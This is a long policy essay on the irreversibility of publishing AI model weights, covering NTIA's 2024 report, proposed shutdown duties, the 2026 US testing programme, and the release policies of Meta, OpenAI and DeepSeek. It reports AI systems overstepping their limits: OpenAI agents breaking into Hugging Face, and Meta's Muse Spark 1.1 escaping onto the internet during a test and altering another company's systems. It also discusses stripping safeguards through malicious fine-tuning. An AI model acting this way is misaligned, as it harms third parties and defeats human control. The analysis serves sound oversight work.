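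The reply has a serious gap because it covers only known kinds of misuse, while Shevlane and others based the argument from permanence on abilities the developer doesn't know about. If a release adds almost no risk of known misuse, its permanence adds almost none either. But developers cannot calculate the added risk from an ability that somebody discovers two years later or creates by training the model further.

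The strongest answer is that a model well behind the best ones is less likely to have unknown abilities. By the time it comes out, millions of people may have used stronger hosted models for a year and would probably have discovered most of what a weaker model can do. This justifies lighter treatment for such a model, but it doesn't apply to an open-weight model that is the most capable in the world. It is also incomplete, because hosted use shows little about what a retrained model could do.

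Defenders can add that no test will prove a model free of unknown abilities, so a rule requiring such proof would prevent every release. Tse and colleagues ask for a test that developers can carry out, in which they train their own model for harmful uses before release, as an attacker would, and compare that version with what people already have.

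## How governments have used the argument, from the 2024 NTIA report on

In October 2023, Section 4.6 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to him on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models, with policy recommendations. NTIA, an agency of the department, delivered the report in July 2024. NTIA accepted that nobody can recall published weights, but still advised against restricting them.

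Biden's order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses, so the drafters already assumed that people would remove the safeguards. They gave this as their example of a security risk from published weights.

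In February 2024, NTIA requested comments through a Federal Register notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA expected open models to benefit small businesses, scientists and people resisting authoritarian governments. It was also concerned that nobody monitors these models after release and that fine-tuning them takes less and less computing power. It noted that neither "open" nor "widely available" had an agreed definition, and invited ideas for both voluntary and mandatory rules. It received 332 comments.

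### What NTIA did with irreversibility

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes the loss of control over downloaded copies much as Toh and Jain later did. It adds that large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Takedown requests are easier to send to a data centre company than to the owner of a laptop running a small model, who is hard to find.

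In the report's chapter on public safety, NTIA wrote that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed", and that the same is true of all digital data in the internet age. It thereby accepted the objection that permanence is not unique to AI. NTIA saw the special danger in how easily people who hold the weights can remove safeguards, and in how nobody will notice unless those people post the result.

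Irreversibility had a larger role in NTIA's definition of marginal risk, which counted a risk only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from search engines or smaller AI models, and posed by future open models beyond the risk from those already public. NTIA explained the third condition by the difficulty of "un-releasing" weights, since a restriction can only work on models that are not yet public.

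That is sensible advice about what to restrict, but it leaves out the risk from models already published, so the baseline rises with each release. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another that is equally unsafe. It did not say how its three conditions would catch such a release.

NTIA also doubted that anyone could produce evidence for a restriction in time. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". On the evidence available in mid-2024, NTIA found that no model helped more with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and that the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear.

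The NTIA report dealt with loss of human control in an endnote. NTIA called the risk speculative because AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own, but noted that people can give an open model more permissions than its developer intended. That view of agents is now out of date, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two years later.

### Collect, evaluate, act

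NTIA weighed three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. Restriction could keep dangerous abilities from non-experts and hostile governments. But it would make advanced AI harder to study, might drive investment abroad, and could violate the First Amendment. It would also do nothing about models that other countries publish. A hands-off policy would burden developers least, but it would leave the government poorly placed to understand or respond to risks.

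NTIA chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also argued that banning releases now would cut off evidence. This is Hanemann's point about learning through use, but it is only partly persuasive here, because NTIA's programme relied heavily on evidence from closed models, which officials can collect without any weights being released.

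In the first of the programme's three steps, the government would collect evidence by auditing the strongest closed models, whose abilities tend to appear in open ones within months or years. It would also set criteria for which models need testing before their weights are released, and publish the test results where possible. For each risk, it would keep a list of warning signs, with thresholds and possible responses.

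Next, officials would evaluate that evidence and track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time open-weight models take to match a new ability in a leading closed model. If the thresholds were crossed and the risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government would act. It could limit a class of models to hosted access, or order platforms not to carry certain weights. It could also take measures that don't restrict models, such as controlling dangerous materials. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before anyone restricted weights.

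An appendix illustrates the method with the risk that AI helps a lone person build a weapon. An agency would ask how much training that person needs and where they could buy the materials. It could then restrict certain classes of models, restrict the materials, or control the data that customers use to fine-tune closed models. NTIA offered the grid as an example of the reasoning, not as proposed policy.

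| Source of the materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Nothing |
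| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

The grid doesn't account for when an agency acts. Once a model's weights are public, restricting that model is no longer realistic and controls on fine-tuning closed models don't apply to it, so the agency can only control materials. In the two cells where the law already controls materials tightly and an amateur could still build the weapon, an agency that acted after release would have no options left.

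### Whether monitoring can answer a harm nobody can recall

NTIA wrote that once an ability appears in an open-weight model, removing it from circulation entirely may be impossible. Its monitoring programme is therefore useful only as a warning about future models.

Suppose a hosted model acquires a dangerous ability in January, and open-weight models will match it eleven months later. If officials need three months to detect the ability, three to agree that it crosses a threshold and six to bring a restriction into force, they finish a month late. These figures are invented, but eleven months is not pessimistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts open models less than a year behind. A government could shorten the delay by agreeing on thresholds and legal powers in advance. NTIA recommended thresholds but did not set any, and it said it had not considered legal authority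 in detail. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

Testing closed models would sometimes give no warning, because an open-weight model might be the first to have an ability, or the ability might appear only after someone retrains the published weights. When the developer is abroad, American officials may see the danger in time and still have no power to stop the release. Monitoring is a fair answer to the case for caution when the ability appears first in a closed model, the government has already decided what it will do, and the developer is under its jurisdiction.

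President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. NTIA's recommendations were advisory, so no agency had a duty to carry them out. In July 2025 the administration's *America's AI Action Plan* left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. NTIA, which had proposed watching for reasons to restrict open weights, was given the job of bringing people together to help smaller businesses adopt open models.

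The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models before and after release, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and continued testing them, including open-weight models from China. This testing covers only the evidence-gathering part of NTIA's plan, which also depended on thresholds that would trigger a decision. The administration did not adopt any such thresholds for open weights in its action plan.

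### Duties to shut down or recall a model

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down other people's copies, so the final text limited the requirement to the developer's own training runs and to models, including modified versions, that the developer controls.

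Without that limit, publishing the weights of a covered model would have been illegal in practice, but the limit also would have let a company meet the duty by switching off its own servers while copies ran elsewhere. SB 1047 addressed those copies only before release, by barring developers from publishing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a modified version would cause catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models based on their cost and size and ignored how people would use them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but includes no shutdown duty.

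The idea returned in Congress in July 2026 with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Any such bill faces the problem California faced. A duty covering every copy would make it unlawful to publish a covered system's weights, while a duty covering only the copies a developer controls would not address those that can't be switched off.

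The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from preparing the technical documentation that others must keep for regulators and business customers. They must still respect copyright law and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

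The Act's preamble says that early notice of a systemic-risk model is especially valuable when its developer plans an open-source release, because compliance may be harder to achieve afterwards. This is a modest use of the irreversibility argument, since it justifies telling regulators sooner and does not forbid the release. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but a provider that has published the weights can do this only for its own service and download page. The Commission's power is therefore weakest for the models whose problems are hardest to correct, and early notice is the only provision that compensates for this weakness.

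China regulates AI mainly when it is offered as a service. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer it to the public in China, and exempt those that develop a model without doing so. China's nonbinding *AI Safety Governance Framework* has warned since its first version in September 2024 that a security flaw in a foundation model passes to the models that others build on it. This warning reflects the concern that flaws are hard to repair after release, but not the concern that released weights cannot be recalled.

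The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for an international process begun at Britain's 2023 summit, says that open-weight models bring large benefits, particularly to people with few resources. It also says that nobody can recall the models after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where no one is watching. The report shows that governments now rarely dispute that release is irreversible. It does not recommend policies, and a government can accept its findings and still decide for or against allowing open release.

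### The testing programme of August 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme in which developers could give the government access to a cutting-edge model for up to 30 days before release, so that officials could test its ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 4 August the White House told leading AI companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026).

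The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption covered Chinese models, while Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) described it as an exemption for American models, which officials might still review if their capabilities increased sharply.

The position seemed to shift within days. On 12 August Wired reported that the White House planned to include open models once they matched the strongest closed ones. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) connected the change to irreversibility, noting that a powerful open model is difficult to recall once released. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, cautioned that this was only a plan and that the White House had published no thresholds or list of models. It added that Trump's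 order expressly rules out treating the review as a licence to publish. On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret, so outsiders could not check whether officials had carried out the plan.

The White House gave little public explanation for the exemption. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He argued that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. The pace of change in AI is a fair objection to detailed rules, but a weaker one to testing before release, which matters more when a model spreads quickly.

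The exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument that releasing weights is irreversible. In June the government had got Fable 5 switched off within hours, yet it chose to test hosted models in advance and exempt open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once they are released. The exemption could be defended on the ground that NTIA's plan also centred on testing closed models, because they show what open models will soon be able to do. But NTIA also wanted some models tested before their weights were released, and thresholds that would lead to action. Testing closed models also gives little warning when Chinese open models rival the best American ones, as The Straits Times reported.

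Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that this plan was no reason to excuse the new version from the same tests.

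One objection MacCarthy addresses is that testing is pointless because people will remove an open model's safeguards. He replies that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too, though the providers of closed models can at least respond. A better reply is that testers can examine what a model can do with its safeguards removed, and the results still hold after someone downloads the model.

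The other objection is that a ban on a dangerous open model could not be enforced. Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun control leaves guns only to outlaws. He says users would still need a site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company to run the model, and a US ban can reach both. That is an overstatement, since Mistral released a model over BitTorrent and many models run on private machines. But he is right that a ban can be worthwhile without reaching every copy. Making a model hard to find and hard to run on commercial servers would keep it from most casual users, though the people determined to find it are the main concern for the worst harms. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't reach foreign hosts and customers, and proposes an agreement with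 China, using access to the American market as leverage.

Secrecy makes any verdict on a release harder to trust. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* criticises the programme because the public cannot learn which models it covers, what criteria officials use or who the evaluators are. This secrecy would matter most if officials extended the programme to open weights and wrongly cleared a model, because outside experts would have had no chance to object before the weights were released, when objecting could still help.

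The administration's direction has since been mixed. In October its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, and it dropped a request that American companies not share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. But on 24 November a White House official said the administration's long-standing policy was "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

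### Bills in Congress and dependence on China

The most developed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, treats open and closed developers largely alike. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers.

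The audits could help with open weights if they came before release. Incident reports would help less, because a company often won't learn what happens when others run its published weights on their own computers, and its report can improve only the next model. As of mid-September, the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the floor in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

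Senate negotiators have considered a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. For open weights, a power to block is far more useful before publication than after, but the First Amendment objection is also strongest before publication.

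Others in Washington worry that the United States publishes too few weights. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The evaluation would come before the irreversible step, and the schedule would set an expectation of release, which answers the fear that a temporary delay will become permanent control. The think tank concedes that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

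In November two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American requests through the routing service OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. When companies pay for access through a provider, American models can cost up to 30 times as much. The committees fear that the United States will depend on China, and Uren welcomes their advice to build up American open models.

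Irreversibility weakens part of that fear. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can withdraw Anysphere's copy of K2.5. Chinese companies could stop publishing new versions, but American firms would still have working, though ageing, models. The committees also warn that ordinary security tests may miss problems hidden in a model. If a problem were found, each company would have to find and replace its own copies.

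## What developers have said and done before releasing weights

The Trump administration's 2025 action plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers, so companies have written most of the rules about publishing weights in the United States. Several of the largest companies admit that they cannot take weights back, but they disagree about what follows from this. Few of their releases show clearly that this affected the company's decisions.

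### What companies wrote when they published

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, a few months after the first LLaMA leaked, this time letting almost anyone download the weights for research or business. In *Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* (2023), Touvron and colleagues at Meta argued that open release, "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society". Before the release, more than 350 people had tried to get harmful answers from the model.

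Meta published Llama 2 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights but delayed the 34-billion version because it had not had time to test it enough. It then used the 34-billion version as a starting point for Code Llama, a programming model it published in August 2023. Meta made the delay for safety, but the issue was unfinished testing of a middle-sized model, and the largest one was already out.

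Mark Zuckerberg made the company's fullest case a year later in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter that accompanied Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. He treated the developer's loss of control as a selling point, whereas Seger and colleagues had complained that open release has no "undo" function. Businesses, he wrote, do not want to depend on a supplier that can alter a model, change the terms or stop serving it, and a business with its own copy doesn't have to.

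On safety, he separated accidents from deliberate misuse. He expected fewer accidents with open models because outsiders can examine them. For misuse, he proposed asking whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with information from a search engine. That is a stricter test than comparing the model with rivals' models. He also expected large institutions to use AI to keep small bad actors in check. He doubted that secrecy would stop hostile states, because their spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

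The thumb-drive argument applies to states and other skilled thieves. A stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one, but a thief usually has reason to keep it private, while publication also makes it available to fraudsters. Zuckerberg was more guarded in a July 2025 memo on what he called personal superintelligence, writing that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

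Google released the first Gemma models, with about 2 and 7 billion weights, in February 2024. In the technical report, *Gemma: Open Models Based on Gemini Research and Technology* (2024), the Gemma team acknowledged that "this release is irreversible" and that the harms of open models were not yet well defined. It concluded that Google should match its precautions to the risk, which it judged negligible because people could already use larger systems.

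For a model of 7 billion weights in 2024, that was a good argument. Google also gave up very little by admitting irreversibility, because it kept its strongest models, the Gemini series, on its own servers. When Google released Gemma 3, which was better at science, in March 2025, it added tests of whether the model could help people make harmful substances, and reported a low risk.

In 2025 OpenAI announced its first language model with published weights since GPT-2. On 11 July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release, planned for the following week. He said that the company needed time for more safety tests, and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. In their model card, which describes their abilities and tests, OpenAI wrote that determined attackers could retrain them for harm "without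 the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

Other developers released strong models without mentioning that release is irreversible. When Mistral AI announced its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it said the instruction-tuned version had no moderation mechanisms and invited users to help develop some. Alibaba's Qwen team introduced Qwen3 in April 2025 with test scores and advice on running it. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 explained how the company had trained the model to reason, but did not discuss the consequences of releasing it.

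DeepSeek added a safety assessment to the revised R1 paper that *Nature* published that September. The assessment rated the model by itself as moderately safe, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as safer when used with DeepSeek's own risk controls. Those controls do not come with the download. Mistral has since noted the same limit for the service-side safeguards of its Mistral Large 4.

### Meta's thresholds

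A company that admits it cannot recall weights can decide in advance which models it will not publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025, including Meta and Amazon but not DeepSeek or Mistral. Amazon promised not to deploy a model that exceeded its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

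Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) starts with a few catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. One is an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios, meaning ways someone could bring it about, and estimates how much a model would help.

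If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of these scenarios, and Meta cannot reduce the risk under its planned form of release, Meta calls the risk critical and stops development. If the model would help significantly but would not enable the whole scenario, the risk is high, and Meta withholds the model and limits access to a small research team until the risk is lower. If the model would give no significant help, the risk is moderate, and Meta can release it with suitable precautions.

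Meta assesses a model in the form it plans to release, allowing for tools that an attacker might add. The same model could therefore pass as a hosted service with filters and monitoring but fail as a download. A model crosses Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario. This makes the threshold harder to cross over time, because once another company's public weights enable a scenario, no later model is unique in enabling it. Meta could still place a later model in the high category if the model gave attackers significant extra help.

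Meta published two Llama 4 models in April 2025, two months after the framework. It had also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but postponed it because of disappointing performance, according to press reports. In 2026 Meta kept Muse Spark closed but planned to publish the weights of version 1.2.

Hosting one version and publishing the weights of a later one lets Meta learn before it takes an irreversible step. This helps only if Meta is willing to change its plan when it finds problems. According to MacCarthy, who wrote after the security-test incident with version 1.1, Meta still intended to publish.

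### Retraining a model for misuse before releasing it

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make its open models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning. The developer trains its own model to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks, as a capable attacker would, then measures both the altered model and the one it intends to publish.

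Seger and colleagues had recommended such tests in 2023. A test of the original gpt-oss alone would mostly have measured its refusals.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it in a programming environment on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its researchers could probably make the model more capable at these tasks than a typical misuser would.

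They then compared the retrained gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

| Comparison | Result | What OpenAI took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model o3 | The retrained gpt-oss did worse in both areas | OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" level for both, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards |
| Existing open-weight models | The retrained gpt-oss may have been slightly ahead in biology | On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models, without retraining, came close to it |

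OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the dangerous biological abilities of open-weight models, and its researchers wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release it. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang had reviewed the method. OpenAI listed in the model card which of their recommendations it had and had not followed.

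The trial by Hong and colleagues offers some independent support, though it was too small to be conclusive. Beginners who used o3 and other hosted models showed no clear gain on the main laboratory tasks, and a model that is weaker than o3 even after retraining would probably not have helped them more.

The comparison with o3 is not fully reassuring, because a criminal may prefer a weaker model that they can run at home, where OpenAI cannot monitor or ban them. The "High" threshold was also close. In July 2025, OpenAI had decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT agent, a newer hosted product, as having reached that level in biology.

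The study also cannot show what people will be able to do with gpt-oss in later years. Its "worst case" is the worst that OpenAI's researchers could achieve in the summer of 2025, and others can try again with better methods and tools. A developer could repeat the experiment every year and publish the results, but a bad result in 2027 would only help defenders prepare, because the weights could not be recalled. Retraining before release is still the best test any of these companies has described for open weights, and it reduces the uncertainty that Shevlane thought made permanence matter.

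A strict test also binds only the company that runs it. Soon after gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models without a comparable test.

### DeepSeek before its policy

According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek signed a set of Chinese industry commitments on AI safety in December 2024. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* cited a person familiar with the matter who said the company had tested its models internally for severe risks, though it had published no results. When DeepSeek released V3.2's weights in late 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have run any safety tests beforehand.

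These reports are compatible because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer ran no tests or did not publish them. DeepSeek was not unusual in leaving this unclear. An October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, found published safety results for about 31 (3.6%) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, wrote in August that the Chinese government was moving towards a system in which companies could release basic abilities freely, frontier abilities would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. DeepSeek then commissioned Concordia AI, which had helped write the framework for the GLM models, to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model. Concordia published the assessment on 25 November. If the digits in the model's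 name are a date, the assessment came more than three months after that version was finished, which is late for a model whose weights are already public.

### The policy of 3 December 2026

On 3 December, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk in the transparency section of its website. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), published by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, is the fullest account. DeepSeek repeated its commitment to open weights, saying they speed up research, let outsiders check how models behave and let users keep their data on their own machines. It also set conditions under which it would not publish a model's weights.

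The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers, and loss of human control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with two groups of reference models and assigns it one of three levels.

| Level | How the model compares in that area | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | It passes the usual evaluations |
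| L2 | Equal to or stronger than the strongest open-weight model, but weaker than frontier models | DeepSeek analyses how close it is to fixed "red lines", applies strict precautions, considers a staged release, and gets explicit approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or stronger than frontier models | DeepSeek does not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin that the company has documented internally |

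TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns a level for each area, so a model's overall ranking does not determine its levels. A model that trails its rivals on general tests could still be L3 for cyberattacks. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers precautions that still work after release, which excludes filters in its own service.

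刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek assesses the weights separately from hosted access through its website or API, because the safeguards on its servers are not released with the weights. Before publishing any model, the company must therefore test it without those safeguards in all four areas.

Exame (2026) points out that approving a model for hosted access does not mean approving the release of its weights. DeepSeek could decide that an L3 model is safe enough to offer on its own servers, where it can block requests, and still withhold the weights or decide about them later. Exame adds that the company had not announced the closure of any particular model.

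Before each decision, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release reduce the risk enough. 刘 gives deception as an example. A model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so presents a different risk from one that has both the ability and the tendency. This distinction is less useful for published weights than for hosted models, because a user can train the tendency into a model that already has the ability.

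DeepSeek also records how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and what the model adds both on its own and to the accumulated risk. Recording the accumulated risk partly addresses Alaga and Chen's warning about baselines, but it is less clear how much weight the committee must give that risk.

DeepSeek's red lines for open release follow a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), describes five red lines across four areas. Each depends on where people would use the model, who might misuse it and which dangerous abilities it would give them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

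DeepSeek says that after publishing a model it will monitor news and research about it and take reports of problems from the public. It also relies on licence terms that forbid the harms it has listed.

### How firmly the policy would bind DeepSeek

The levels are relative, so the same ability can later fall to a lower level. Suppose that on some test of cyberattack skill the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the best hosted models score 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 85 would be L3. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 90, an identical DeepSeek model would be L1, and the company could publish it without a red-line analysis.

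An L1 model is by definition weaker than something people can already download, so releasing it cannot raise the highest ability available in open weights. Any DeepSeek model that would raise that ceiling is at least L2 and must be checked against the red lines. Each of the ten small steps that together raised risk by 22% would have needed that check if it had raised the ceiling. The weakness is that another developer can raise the ceiling without any such check, and DeepSeek may then follow.

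The L3 rule depends on the safety margin. 程 asks how DeepSeek will measure this margin, which the company only has to document internally. The committee that oversees the policy has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it thinks necessary. A committee like this can stop a careless release, but everyone with a vote works for a company that gains users from publishing weights. 刘 and 观察者网 doubt that safety would reliably take priority over commercial interests if the two conflicted.

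DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with each release. The card will confirm that the assessment took place, summarise the results, including any from outsiders, and give the reasons for the decision. When DeepSeek publishes weights, though, the card comes out at the same time, too late for an objection to stop the release. Publishing the assessment a month before the weights would briefly delay the release, but outsiders could examine the margin and object in time.

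The rules that 程 and 刘 describe also don't include anything like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. A test without service-side safeguards shows what the model does when nobody filters its answers, but the model still has the refusals that DeepSeek trained into it, which a user can remove. The red-line analysis considers who might misuse the model and which abilities they would gain, so it could cover retrained versions if DeepSeek decided to include them.

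By 4 December the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's site. 观察者网, working from copies that users had saved, found no explanation. The company may have been correcting the text or reconsidering it. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says that DeepSeek called the rules precautionary commitments for a period without settled regulation and expected to revise them as expert opinion and international agreements develop. A company can withdraw a voluntary policy at any time, but weights already published under it remain available.

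### Which decisions changed

OpenAI's July 2025 delay of its open-weight model is the decision most clearly connected to permanence, because Altman gave permanence as the reason. The delay lasted about three weeks, and OpenAI then released the model as planned. It was a real check, since the tests could have come out differently, but because they ended in approval, they don't show what OpenAI would have done after a bad result.

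Some developers have changed the model instead of the release schedule. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data to remove some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba, like Tencent with Hy4, announced steps to reduce the offensive cyber abilities of its advanced models. Changes like these suit open weights because they affect the file that people download and don't depend on a server. They cannot stop someone from trying to teach the model the missing skills later, although doing so should take more work than removing a refusal.

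It is unclear how much fear of an irreversible mistake motivated the Chinese companies. Ding and Anderson connected the companies' moves to a proposed US export ban, and a company may weaken a model to keep its foreign customers. The motive makes little difference to people whose systems are safer as a result, but it is important for predicting whether a company would do the same once the threat of a ban had passed.

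The same doubt applies to companies that keep their strongest models closed, such as Google with Gemini, Meta with Muse Spark and Alibaba with its latest flagship Qwen. The permanence of a release gives them a respectable reason to withhold weights, but they also have a financial reason, since they can sell access to their models and releasing the weights would let competitors do the same.

The models a company withholds are better evidence of its motives than its statements are. A company that cares mainly about revenue would withhold whatever sells best, while one that cares mainly about misuse would withhold models that score high on tests of dangerous abilities, even if they had little commercial value, and publish profitable models that score low. DeepSeek's levels could make that difference visible because they separate dangerous abilities from general strength. If the policy returns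 and DeepSeek hosts a model without publishing its weights, the promised model card ought to include the company's reasons.

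## Whether a released model can be withdrawn or made safe afterwards

Developers cannot recall model weights once they are public, and those who hold weights back or test them for months first assume that they can do little after release. But people still need a place to find the file, hardware to run it and a reason to prefer it to newer models. Developers can also try to build protections into the weights that survive the download. If these controls worked well, irreversibility would matter much less.

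### What happened to models that developers removed

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, an open language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required toxicity test. By then several people had downloaded it, and they reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had already put it on its servers. After the withdrawal, OctoAI still invited readers of its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* to try the model, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned".

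The researchers had missed a step and had not reported any particular danger, so the surviving copies may have done no harm. When the model was deleted, the team's older models, which had more than 100,000 downloads a month, also became private. This threatened to break other people's demonstrations that fetched them from Hugging Face, though anyone who had saved a copy could keep using it.

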